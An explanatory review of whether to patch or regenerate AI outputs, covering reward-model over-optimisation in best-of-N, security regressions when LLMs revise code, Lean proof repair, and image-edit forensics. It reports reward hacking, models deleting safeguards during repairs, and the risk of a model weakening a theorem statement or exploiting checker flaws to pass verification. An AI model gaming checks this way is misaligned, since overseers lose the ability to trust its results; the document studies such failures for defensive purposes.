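*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares choosing the highest-scoring output to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the item's worth. Similarly, the output with the highest score is likely to be one whose reward model score is too high, and a larger pool of outputs contains more extreme errors.

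A small example shows how a rise can turn into a fall. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct and the reward model scores them above ordinary wrong answers. But 1% of its answers are wrong in a way that earns an even higher score. Best-of-N then succeeds if the pool contains at least one correct answer and none of these overrated ones, which has the probability:

0.99^N − 0.69^N

This is 30% for one attempt, 79% for five and 88% for ten, then falls to 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. At first, a larger pool helps mainly by making it more likely that a correct answer is included. Once that is almost certain, more attempts mainly raise the chance of including an overrated one.

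A decline isn't inevitable. Wahi notes that an evaluator that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the output it scores highest does no harm. Khalaf and colleagues show that, under certain mathematical assumptions, true quality either keeps rising as N grows, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start.

The rise and fall occurs in practice. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer GSM8K math problems and used a reward model to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per question. On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

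### Remedies for over-optimisation

One remedy is to limit the number of candidates, N. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of outputs with known true quality to find the N at which quality peaks. This works because, under their assumptions, quality changes direction at most once as N increases. But someone must first establish the true quality of the sample, and a new type of task may need a new sample.

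Soft best-of-N picks an output at random instead of always taking the one with the highest score. The probability of picking an output is proportional to e^(λr), where r is its score and λ controls how much the score matters. If λ is 1, the method picks an output that scores 3 over one that scores 2 about 73% of the time. At λ = 0 the scores have no effect, and at very high values the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. HedgeTune can choose λ as well as N.

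Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates for each request and returns the highest-scoring one. Its only setting is the average number of candidates. Their analysis shows that, for a given average score, it keeps the outputs almost as close to the model's usual ones as is mathematically possible.

Yu, Wu and Block instead lower the scores of unusual outputs, on the grounds that a reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike those it learned from. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. If the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, and its score goes down:

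adjusted score = r − λ × prediction error

The system then chooses the answer with the highest adjusted score. The table shows peak accuracy and accuracy with 512 candidates. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, so the other two rows show how well it works on unfamiliar tasks.

| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
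| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and reduced it on the other tests. The figures for 512 candidates are the more realistic guide, since in practice nobody knows in advance how many candidates will give the highest accuracy. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that the reward model's scores were a poor guide to correctness on those tasks, and a penalty can't add information the scores lack.

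Accuracy also depends on the strength of the penalty. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy with 512 candidates was 72.5% with a light penalty and 81.0% with a heavy one. An earlier method limited how far the selected answers as a whole could move from the model's usual ones. It had strong mathematical guarantees, but Yu and colleagues argue that it was too conservative because it penalised all unusual answers equally, including good ones. Their own penalty can also penalise a correct answer that takes an unusual approach.

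These remedies were developed for independent attempts by an unchanged model. A system could apply the same penalty to revisions, but an output that corrects a rare fault may be unusual. The penalty could therefore favour a more ordinary output that still contains the fault.

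## Does repeated repair make code less secure?

Repeated revision can make code less secure, especially when each request is for a new feature or more speed. When the revisions respond to reported security faults, average security usually improves, but some repairs remove existing protections. No published study appears to compare the security of repaired code with that of fresh attempts made on the same budget, so there is no direct evidence that regenerating would be safer.

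Functional tests check that a program does what it should. They seldom check what else it allows, so a program can pass them all and still let one user read another's files. Many systems therefore also use a security scanner, which searches the code for known insecure patterns without running it.

### What three studies count as a security loss

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten pieces of C and Java code that scanners and experts had found free of vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each one ten times for each of four kinds of request, producing 400 versions. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, used a similar design with 24 small Python and Java programs.

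In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied repair in the usual sense. Models wrote configurations for cloud services and had up to five rounds to fix the faults that a syntax checker and a scanner reported.

All three studies tested revision, but they measured different things:

| Study | Request in each round | What counts as a loss | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues | Make the code faster, add features, make it more secure, or just improve it | More critical vulnerabilities | 37.6% more after five rounds |
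| Chen and colleagues | The same four kinds | More vulnerabilities in the last version than in the first | 43.7% of runs with GPT-4o |
| Agyekum and Santos | Fix the reported faults | A security check that passes before a round and fails after it | 13.8% of runs on an inclusive count, 3.3% on a strict one |

These percentages can't be compared because they measure different things. Suppose a run fixes five vulnerabilities and introduces one. Its security improved by the second row's measure, but it contains a regression by the third row's, even if a later round fixes the new vulnerability.

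### Revising code that had nothing wrong with it

The 37.6% figure appears in the abstract of Shukla and colleagues' paper, but the results don't include the counts behind it. The starting code can't be the baseline, because it had no known vulnerabilities and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The results also give more informative figures, an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities per sample in the earliest versions, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three rounds.

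The number of vulnerabilities varied widely with the type of request. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, requests for efficiency to 124, vague requests to "improve" the code to 67, and requests for better security to 38. In one efficiency run, GPT-4o removed the bounds checks from a memory function in the first round. By the seventh round, it had written its own memory manager, which in several places used memory after releasing it.

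The requests to improve security are the closest to repair, but the code had no known fault, so they resemble repairs prompted by false flags. About 27% of these rounds made the code more secure overall, mostly early in a run. Later rounds often undid the gains, for example by replacing standard cryptographic functions with faulty custom ones. The study covers only ten samples and one model, which is now obsolete.

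Chen and colleagues also found that vulnerabilities increased more often in feature runs than in security runs. With GPT-4o, 52.8% of the feature runs and 28.6% of the security runs ended with more vulnerabilities than they began with. The counts came from the Semgrep scanner and included minor vulnerabilities.

For three other models, the researchers counted only high-severity and critical vulnerabilities. The share of runs that ended worse was much lower, at 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Because the counting rules differed, these results are not evidence that the three models are safer than GPT-4o.

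The share of runs that end worse also leaves out how many end better. Over ten rounds of revision, the average number of serious vulnerabilities per program rose by 0.13 with GPT-5-Nano, hardly changed with Claude and fell by 0.13 with DeepSeek. By this measure, revision did little damage on average, although a minority of programs clearly got worse.

### Why scanners miss deleted safeguards

Most scanner rules describe dangerous code. *SPLASH* (2026) explains that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

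In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asked the model to simplify some code, and it deleted the function that validated user input. The code still built its database queries safely, so the scanner reported nothing new. In another example, the user asked for an administrator shortcut, and the model added a route that skipped the permission check.

The same thing can happen when a model repairs a real vulnerability. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) tested whether models given insecure code to fix would remove the insecure pattern and replace it with a proper defence. The models did both in 77% of repairs. In another 16%, they removed the insecure pattern without adding the defence. For instance, a repair might delete a call to MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords, and store the passwords as plain text. A scanner that looks only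 for MD5 would accept this code, even though it is less secure than the original.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scanners miss. On one benchmark, two scanners together flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed a security test. On another, built from tasks that trigger scanner alerts, the scanners caught 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, but a separate judge rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs secure.

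False flags can be harmful because models tend to act on them. In one set of tasks, the scanner flagged a network setting that the instructions required. Although the models were prompted to put the task first, they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the programs unreachable.

A falling number of scanner alerts is therefore weak evidence of better security. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), returning findings to the model cut the number of alerts by 42%, or by 57% when the feedback included more detail, but static analysers also did the counting. Lunghi and colleagues used a separate judge, a language model that they had compared with human experts. On the benchmark most favourable to scanners, the scanner-guided methods significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons. The judge confirmed a significant gain in secure, working programs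 in only two. (The judge is imperfect too, and the two experts agreed with each other on only 66% of the programs.)

### Four gates against hidden damage

An obvious precaution is to run a scanner after every round and reject any version with new vulnerabilities. Chen and colleagues tested this and several other gates on GPT-5-Nano. To measure damage the scanner missed, they had Claude Opus 4.5, which played no part in accepting or rejecting versions, review the first and last versions for problems such as missing checks.

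| Gate after each round | Runs with more serious vulnerabilities, according to the scanner | Runs with more hidden security problems, according to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Scanner | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Tests and scanner | 0% | 12.5% |
| All four gates | 0% | 2.1% |

The scanner gate eliminated the losses that the scanner could detect but did not prevent hidden ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gate made hidden losses more common, because the model attempted larger rewrites once its code was passing the scanner.

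The evidence for that is weak. The rates of 12.5% and 20.8% match 12 and 20 runs out of 96, a difference that chance could explain. The model also changed about as many lines with the scanner gate (71,348) as without it (71,998), which doesn't fit the explanation. When the gate also included tests, the rate was the same as with no gate.

The reduction to 2.1%, or two runs out of 96, is too large to dismiss in this way. To be accepted, a new version had to pass four gates:

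1. The program passes all its tests.
2. The scanner reports no increase in serious vulnerabilities.
3. The numbers of added and deleted lines stay within set limits.
4. Every essential safeguard is still in place.

The fourth gate addresses the scanner's blind spot. Before each round, software lists the code's safeguards, which the paper calls anchors. It looks for functions with names such as "validate" or "sanitize" and for code that raises an error when a user lacks permission. It also traces the route from user input to sensitive operations, such as opening a file, and marks the checks along the way, which can find safeguards with unusual names.

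If a version fails a gate, the model receives an explanation and tries again. If it runs out of tries, the system goes back to the last accepted version. The system also adds lessons from the failures to later prompts, which raised the share of successful retries from 23% to 53%. The drawback of the stricter rules was that the system completed only 77% of the requested changes.

The 2.1% figure also depends on one model's judgement. Chen and colleagues confirmed their example cases by hand but recommend treating the model's results as a trend, not an exact count.

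### When does a failed check count as a regression?

Agyekum and Santos used 458 tasks written for Terraform, a language that describes cloud resources such as storage and networks. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote the configurations, and the scanner Checkov applied 30 security checks to them. The data cover 5,968 runs and 4,440 repair steps with scanner results from before and after each step.

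One check can apply to several resources, which makes a regression hard to define. Suppose a configuration has two encrypted storage buckets, and one loses its encryption when the model restructures the code to fix something else. The inclusive count records a regression because the encryption check passed before and now fails for one bucket. The strict count does not, because it requires a check to go from passing for every resource to failing for every resource, and this check still passes for the other bucket.

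The strict count misses a real regression, the bucket that lost its encryption. The inclusive count can include checks where nothing changed. If one bucket was encrypted and the other was not, both before and after the repair, the check appears among the earlier passes and the later failures, so it counts as a regression. The true rate probably lies between the two results.

The per-run rates, 13.8% and 3.3%, also understate the risk of each repair. There were more runs than measured repair steps, so at least 1,528 runs had no step in which a regression could appear. Of the measured repair steps, 24.8% contained a regression on the inclusive count and 5.2% on the strict count.

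Even so, repair improved the configurations overall. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% in the first versions to 83.4% after four rounds, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. The later averages cover only the runs still going, so harder tasks may explain part of that drop.

Earlier studies of this kind of repair missed the regressions because they reported the best result so far, which can never fall. If a run passes 24 checks, then 28, then 25, the best result so far is 24, then 28, then 28. This is a fair measure if the system saves every version and delivers the best one, but not if it delivers the last one. A rising pass rate can also hide regressions, since a version that fixes five checks and breaks two still scores higher.

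On the inclusive count, 36.6% of the checks that regressed passed again later in the run, usually after the next round. A system that stopped at the first regression would miss these recoveries. Agyekum and Santos suggest a limit of three rounds, after which the pass rate barely improved.

### Does changing more code do more damage?

In 79.0% of the steps with a regression, the model had restructured the configuration, meaning that the number of resource blocks changed by at least two or a resource type appeared or disappeared. Steps with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. Typically, the model dropped a security setting while rewriting several resources to fix an error.

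This is an argument for smaller patches, not against repair. A patch confined to the faulty resource would leave the other resources' security settings unchanged. Regenerating the whole output would discard those settings, and the model would have to get each one right again.

However, the data don't prove that large changes cause regressions. Agyekum and Santos do not report how often the model restructured the code in steps without a regression. If it did so in 75% of them, the 79.0% figure would mean little. Larger configurations also have more lines to change and more places for a check to fail. And 15.5% of the steps with a regression made only small edits, such as changing a single value.

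Some of the pattern also comes from how regressions are counted. In runs where the prompt included security documentation, Mistral changed a median of 32 lines per step and Gemini changed 8. On the inclusive count, 33% to 41% of Mistral's runs had a regression, compared with 2% to 5% of Gemini's, but on the strict count neither model had any regressions.

Chen and colleagues found only a weak link between the amount of code changed and the loss of security, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.16. In their study, the tests-only gate led to about 41,000 changed lines and the most hidden damage, while the four gates together allowed about 58,000 changed lines and had the least. Deleting a safeguard may take only a few lines, so a limit on the size of changes needs to be combined with a rule about which lines can't be changed.

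Writing only the changed lines can make code less secure. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) had six models modify programs in response to new requests, either by writing out the whole program or by writing a diff, a list of lines to remove and add. All six produced fewer programs that were both correct and secure when they wrote diffs. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the share fell from 48.1% to 37.7%.

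Many of the failures were broken programs, but security also suffered. The published figures imply that 23% to 33% of the working programs were insecure when the models wrote them out in full, compared with 26% to 43% when they wrote diffs. This shows that a smaller edit is not necessarily safer, although the tasks were to change what the program should do, not to repair flagged faults, and the models chose which lines to edit.

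Evidence from actual repairs gives more support to a narrow scope. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, had models repair vulnerabilities in web applications written by ChatGPT, then tested the results with simulated attacks and functional tests. Single-file repairs were the most reliable and whole-project repairs the least. Repairing a single file is also easier, so scope may not be the only reason.

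### The missing comparison with fresh attempts

None of the three main studies generated new programs as an alternative to revising the old ones. The closest evidence comes from Han, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SecReason*, who used tasks on which two models had already produced vulnerable code. They compared six approaches and judged the results with functional tests and simulated attacks. Four of the six are relevant here:

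- The model writes one program from the original prompt.
- The model writes one program from a prompt that also describes the relevant weakness and how to avoid it.
- The model writes a program, and if a scanner flags it, revises the whole program up to twice.
- Software scans the draft code in the model's reasoning and inserts a warning there, so that the model can correct the draft before it answers.

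The table shows the share of runs that produced secure, working code on two benchmarks.

| Approach | Qwen, CWEval | Gemma, CWEval | Qwen, SecCodeBench | Gemma, SecCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 14.4% | 4.5% | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Prompt with security guidance | 87.7% | 91.0% | 64.6% | 67.7% |
| Revision after a scanner warning | 84.6% | 96.1% | 67.2% | 77.3% |
| Warning during reasoning | 88.2% | 98.1% | 72.8% | 81.4% |

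Fresh attempts without guidance would probably do badly on these tasks. Even if a perfect evaluator chose the best of three attempts, the rates in the first row imply that it would find a secure, working program at most 13% to 37% of the time. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the researchers selected tasks on which the models had failed. But a single program written with guidance did nearly as well as revision in three of the four columns. For Qwen on CWEval, it did slightly better and used 40% fewer tokens. Much of the benefit of repair may therefore come from telling the model about the weakness, which a system can do without showing it the failed code.

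But both kinds of help were unrealistically good. The guidance always described the right type of weakness, and the scanner's rules came from the models' own mistakes on the same tasks. When Han and colleagues derived rules from half of the tasks, the rules caught 97% of the insecure programs in that half and 7% of those in the other half. When the scanner used its standard rules and the models were warned during reasoning, Qwen produced secure, working code in only 28% of its runs and Gemma in 23%.

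Lunghi and colleagues also compared the methods' token use. On the benchmark that favours scanners, 52.5% of single drafts from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash were both secure and functional. Backtracking to the line before each alert raised this to 64.4% and used 1.7 times as many tokens. Repeated revision guided by scanner reports reached 66.2% but used 9.8 times as many tokens as a single draft. That would be enough to generate about nine fresh drafts instead, an alternative the study did not test. No method significantly improved the results of the other two models.

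A direct test could adapt the design that Verma used for correctness. It would start from the same set of insecure programs and give each of these methods the same token budget:

- fresh attempts from the original prompt
- fresh attempts with a description of the weakness but not the failed program
- revision with the failed program and a bare notice that it is insecure
- revision with the failed program and the scanner's full complaint
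- a patch that can change only the flagged lines

Every method would use the same scanner to choose the final program. Simulated attacks and functional tests would be the held-out checks, and a reviewer would look for missing safeguards. If the second method did as well as the fourth, a system could pass on its findings about the weakness and discard the code. If the patch did best, that would be much stronger evidence for small repairs than the link between regressions and restructuring.

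## Which result is easier to verify?

A patch is easier to inspect than a regenerated output, because software can show exactly what changed. Inspecting only the patch is enough if someone has already verified the rest of the output and the change can't affect it. Formal proofs come closest to meeting these conditions, since a computer can recheck the whole proof after each repair, but someone still has to confirm that it proves the intended theorem.

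### What a comparison of versions can prove

Software can diff the old and new versions to list every change, without relying on the model's account of what it changed. If all the changes are inside the flagged part, the rest of the output is unchanged.

A revision also has a diff, but it may be long. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a one-line fix was enough, but the model deleted five lines and added 60. A diff is of little use after a fresh attempt because most of the wording is new, even where the meaning is the same. A reviewer therefore has to read everything.

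A diff doesn't show whether the unchanged text was right. The claim checker that Mulakkayala and colleagues tested caught 86% of the claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. If a text contains five such claims and the misses are independent, the chance of catching all five is 0.86^5, or about 47%, so more than half of such texts would keep at least one unsupported claim even if every patch were perfect.

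After a patch, every check that depends on the changed part has to run again, even if the old version passed it, but the other results still stand. A spelling check covers one word at a time, so checking the patch is enough. A check that a column of figures adds up depends on the whole column, so changing one figure means checking the total again. In the vaccine summary, the check on the final order to destroy the stock depends on the date of the failure, so if the date is corrected, the order has to be checked again.

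### When a contract protects the rest

In modular verification, each part of a program has a contract, which states what the part requires from the code that calls it and what it guarantees in return. A developer verifies the part against its contract, then verifies the callers using only the contract. A new version of the part can't break the callers if it requires no more than before and guarantees no less.

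Suppose the vaccine store uses a program with two functions. The first, `time_uncooled`, takes two dates and returns the number of days between them. The second, `is_usable`, calls the first and accepts the stock if the result is 2 or less.

The first function wrongly subtracts only the days of the month, so a failure from 28 March to 2 April comes out as −26 days and the program accepts stock that spent five days without cooling. A patch makes the function use the full dates, so it now fulfils its contract, which hasn't changed. If `is_usable` was already correct under that contract, a reviewer needs to read only the patched function.

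Suppose a later patch makes `time_uncooled` return hours, so that reports can include parts of a day. The new function calculates hours correctly and still returns a number, so a type checker finds no error. But the diff doesn't include the line in `is_usable` that still compares the result with 2. After one day without cooling, the result is 24, and the program rejects usable stock.

Regression testing can catch this by rerunning tests that passed before the change. A test checking that stock is still usable after one day would now fail. A test of `time_uncooled` alone might not help, because the developer who changed the function would probably also change the expected result from 1 to 24.

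Running every test can be slow, so some systems run only the tests that used the changed code last time. That selection would still include the test of `is_usable`, but it could miss a separate program that reads the number from a saved file. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, older tests of existing features caught faulty changes that had passed the developers' test for the issue.

Static analysis can also focus on changes by comparing the alerts from both versions and reporting only the new ones. It still needs to analyse unchanged code, because if a patch lets a function return an empty value, the resulting crash may happen in a caller that nobody edited. A tool that shows alerts only on changed lines would hide the alert for that crash. A deleted safeguard may not trigger an alert at all.

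### What human reviewers can check

A short diff leaves less to read, but the reviewer still has to know what the code should do. People in the PatchDiff audit inspected AI-written changes and could not decide whether they were correct in about two-thirds of cases. The audit didn't compare short changes with long ones, so it doesn't show how many more faults people would catch in a small patch. A direct test would be to plant the same faults in short patches and in full rewrites, then give each version to different reviewers.

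Full human review of very large outputs is impractical. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Reading them at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 working days. An earlier computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, had about 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years to write.

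### Why formal proofs are different

A computer can check the logic of all 13 million lines, so nobody has to read them all to trust it. Hales describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the fundamental rules of logic. Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, takes the statement of a theorem and a proof. People or models usually write the proof as a series of steps called tactics, and a small trusted program called the kernel then checks the result.

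A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, even if the model rarely succeeds, sees every error message and tries thousands of times. As long as the theorem is stated correctly, these repeated attempts can't produce the equivalent of an overfitted patch, which passes the tests but is still wrong.

Proofs also divide well into parts. A long proof usually relies on smaller results called lemmas. The rest of the proof depends only on what each lemma states, so a new proof of the same lemma leaves the rest valid. If a repair changes the statement, everything that uses the lemma needs checking again.

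### Repairing only the failing parts of a proof

*APOLLO* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) describes a system that patches failed Lean proofs:

1. A model writes complete proofs, and software corrects common syntax errors.
2. Lean locates the remaining faults. Software deletes the bad lines or blocks and inserts `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning.
3. Automatic solvers try to fill each gap.
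4. Each gap that remains becomes a separate lemma, which the model tries to prove with up to 32 samples. If these attempts also leave gaps, the process repeats on the smaller pieces.
5. Software puts the pieces together, and Lean checks the whole proof for errors and remaining placeholders.

The table compares APOLLO with generating whole proofs for the 244 competition problems in the test half of the miniF2F benchmark. APOLLO's sample counts are averages and include short proofs of single lemmas, so the token counts are a fairer measure of effort.

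| Model | Whole proofs: samples | Tokens per problem | Solved | APOLLO: samples | Tokens per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 25,600 | 12.7 million | 64.7% | 362 | 179,000 | 65.6% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 1,024 | 4.5 million | 70.8% | 307 | 1.3 million | 75.0% |
| Goedel-V2-8B | 128 | 699,000 | 84.9% | 63 | 344,000 | 84.9% |

These figures overstate the savings in the same way as Arimbur's did for code. The token counts for whole proofs rise in proportion to the number of samples, so they appear to include the full budget even for problems the model solved early. APOLLO, by contrast, stops making repairs once a proof is complete.

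The published results allow a rough correction. Goedel-Prover-SFT never solved 35.3% of the problems, and using the full budget on those alone would average 4.5 million tokens per problem across the whole set, still about 25 times what APOLLO used. For Kimina, the same calculation gives at least 1.3 million tokens, about as many as APOLLO used while solving 4.2 percentage points more of the problems.

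The saving disappears for Goedel-V2, the strongest of the three. It solved 83.3% of the problems within 32 samples. If it had stopped at 32 or 64 samples on the problems it had solved by then, it would have averaged about 260,000 tokens, fewer than APOLLO's 344,000, at the same success rate.

APOLLO also raised the success rates of two general-purpose models from 3–7% to over 40%, but those baselines allowed only one attempt. Without APOLLO, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 24.6% of the problems when allowed 32 attempts. With APOLLO, it solved 40.2% using an average of eight samples. Part of the gain came from correcting syntax that belonged to an older version of Lean.

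### Patching one step at a time

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, patched proofs while a search program was building them. At each point in a proof, a small model proposed several possible next steps. When Lean rejected one, a larger model received the step, the proof state and the error message, and wrote a replacement. The patch left the steps Lean had already accepted unchanged, and it had no later steps to conflict with.

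The test used 1,990 theorems:

| Proposed steps at each point | Solved without repair | Average time | Solved with one repair per rejected step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 30 s | 9.0% | 30 s |
| 3 | 20.9% | 55 s | 23.8% | 84 s |
| 5 | 29.9% | 116 s | 33.5% | 192 s |
| 8 | 34.8% | 201 s | 38.7% | 367 s |

Repair raised the success rate in every row but took extra time, which could be spent just as well on proposing more steps. Eight proposals without repair solved 34.8% in an average of 201 seconds, while five with repair solved 33.5% in 192 seconds.

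Deng and colleagues caution against comparing averages, because theorems that hit the ten-minute limit inflate them. They also compared the methods with the same time limit for each theorem. With eight proposals, repair solved 0.6 percentage points more theorems within 100 seconds and 2.8 points more within 600. Eight was the largest number they tried, so 12 or 16 proposals without repair might have done better.

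The repairs mainly fixed shallow errors. In the run with eight proposals and one repair, the larger model turned only 6.2% of 89,634 rejected steps into valid ones. The rate was 14.6% for steps that had made no progress and 1.8% for type mismatches, which often need a different approach to the proof. The first repair of a step provided 84% to 96% of the total gain.

### Rewriting the whole proof

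Other systems revise the whole proof after each failure. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 problems from a university mathematics competition. Letting the model revise its last attempt using Lean's feedback improved the results more than any other part of the system. Independent attempts helped with easier theorems but almost never proved the hardest ones. In *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026), revision solved a problem from the same competition in five rounds after ten independent attempts had failed, although this is only one problem.

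Whether revision produces a correct proof, and how quickly, depends heavily on the failed proof the system starts from. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, Liu, Yu and He (2026) took ten failed proofs of one theorem and made five separate series of up to 32 revisions from each. Some proofs usually needed only a few revisions, while others rarely became correct.

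Their own system keeps a revision only if a model rates it as more promising than the current proof, and makes fresh attempts when progress stops. On theorems from seven real Lean projects, its success rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than the average for its two main models with 32 independent attempts each. It also made 21.9% fewer model calls than that baseline. Some of the gain came from combining two models with different strengths, since pooling their independent attempts also beat either model alone.

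Parallel attempts explore more possibilities at once but use up a fixed token budget sooner, according to *PPDL* (2026), which tested proof repair in a system similar to Lean.

All of these methods end with the same check of the complete proof, so a patched proof is as trustworthy as a regenerated one. The choice between them can therefore depend on cost and success rate.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

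Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which a^n + b^n ≠ c^n for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Someone would soon notice that mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous. If it covered only some values of n, for example, Lean could accept a valid proof of much less than the theorem's title implied.

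In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. The Lean code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries instead.

Checking a statement can itself be a large task. The AI company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list.

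A model that rewrites the whole file during repair could also change the theorem into one that is easier to prove. Ordinary software can prevent this by keeping the theorem's statement out of the model's control. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), the model rewrites only the body of the proof, and software inserts it beneath a fixed statement. *Maestro* (2026) lets a model replace the proof of one theorem and add supporting results, but not change the statement of any existing theorem.

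In one repair mode, *LLM2Cert* (2026) lets the model replace only a single line that the software has selected. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) instead checks afterwards for files that Lean accepts but whose theorem no longer matches the original.

A file can also pass Lean without a complete proof if it uses `sorry` or assumes an extra axiom. Requena and colleagues use software to reject files that do either, then have a separate model check that the theorem is unchanged and look for subtler tricks.

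### Flaws in the checker, and in the written proof

Lean's kernel can have bugs. On 22 July 2026, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a flaw that could let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, including a false one. It said the flaw did not affect the recommended way to check possibly dishonest proofs, which uses a tool called comparator. Six days later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for another flaw, which attackers could exploit even when comparator was used.

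An independent checker called nanoda did not have the second flaw. But it had an unrelated one, and the researcher who discovered the Lean flaw showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Using two checkers is still safer than using one, because a false proof then has to pass both. These attacks required deliberately malicious code, so they don't suggest that an ordinary repair would pass by accident. They matter more if training or repeated selection rewards a model for any file that the checker accepts.

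A formal proof is also weak evidence that the written proof accompanying it is accurate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system can change an argument while translating it into Lean, so the Lean version can be valid even if the written one has a gap. They report that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match the written proof.

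Patching the Lean version of a proof until it passes may leave the same fault in the written version that people read. Someone has to correct the written version too and check that the two match.

### Which pixels changed?

If an editor pastes a new region into an otherwise untouched picture, anyone with the original can confirm what changed by subtracting one image from the other, because the result is zero outside the edited region. If the editor re-renders the whole picture, nearly every pixel may differ slightly, and the subtraction can't separate harmless rendering differences from small unwanted edits. The comparison has to use files without lossy compression, because JPEG compression also changes pixels everywhere.

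People without the original have to rely on forensic tools. Detectors are used to judge whether a picture contains AI-generated content, and localisers are used to try to mark the edited region.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested detectors on 30,000 sets of three images. Each set contained a real photograph, a version with one inpainted region, and a copy of that version in which software had restored the original pixels outside that region, a step they call Inpainting Exchange. Both edited versions contained the same generated content.

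Restoring the original pixels reduced the accuracy of the commercial detector Hive Moderation from 91.4% to 54.8%, and Sightengine's from 92.6% to 55.5%. Guessing would score 50%. One research detector, B-Free, still scored 81.1% overall, but only 56% when the edited region covered at most a fifth of the picture.

The detectors had mostly been reacting to the background, where the inpainting models' compression and decoding had altered fine detail. One detector flagged 91% of real photographs that had only been compressed and decoded this way, compared with 1% of untouched ones. It flagged 11% of images with generated content in an original background. Nebioglu and colleagues attribute 97% of the background change to compression and decoding alone.

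Localisers show the opposite pattern. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight on edits by several image generators. The best, CAT-Net, scored 0.89 out of 1 for marking the right pixels when the new region had been pasted into the original, but 0.02 when the whole picture had been re-rendered. Another, TruFor, fell from 0.75 to 0.14. Re-rendering removes the contrast that pasting leaves between the new region and the old pixels around it.

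The table combines the two studies. Its rows use different measures, so the useful comparison is across each row.

| Method of checking | New region pasted into the original | Whole picture re-rendered |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the original | Shows exactly which pixels changed | Shows small changes almost everywhere |
| Hive Moderation (detector) | 54.8% accuracy | 91.4% accuracy |
| CAT-Net (localiser) | 0.89 | 0.02 |
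| People without the original | 56.2% correct | 63.8% correct |

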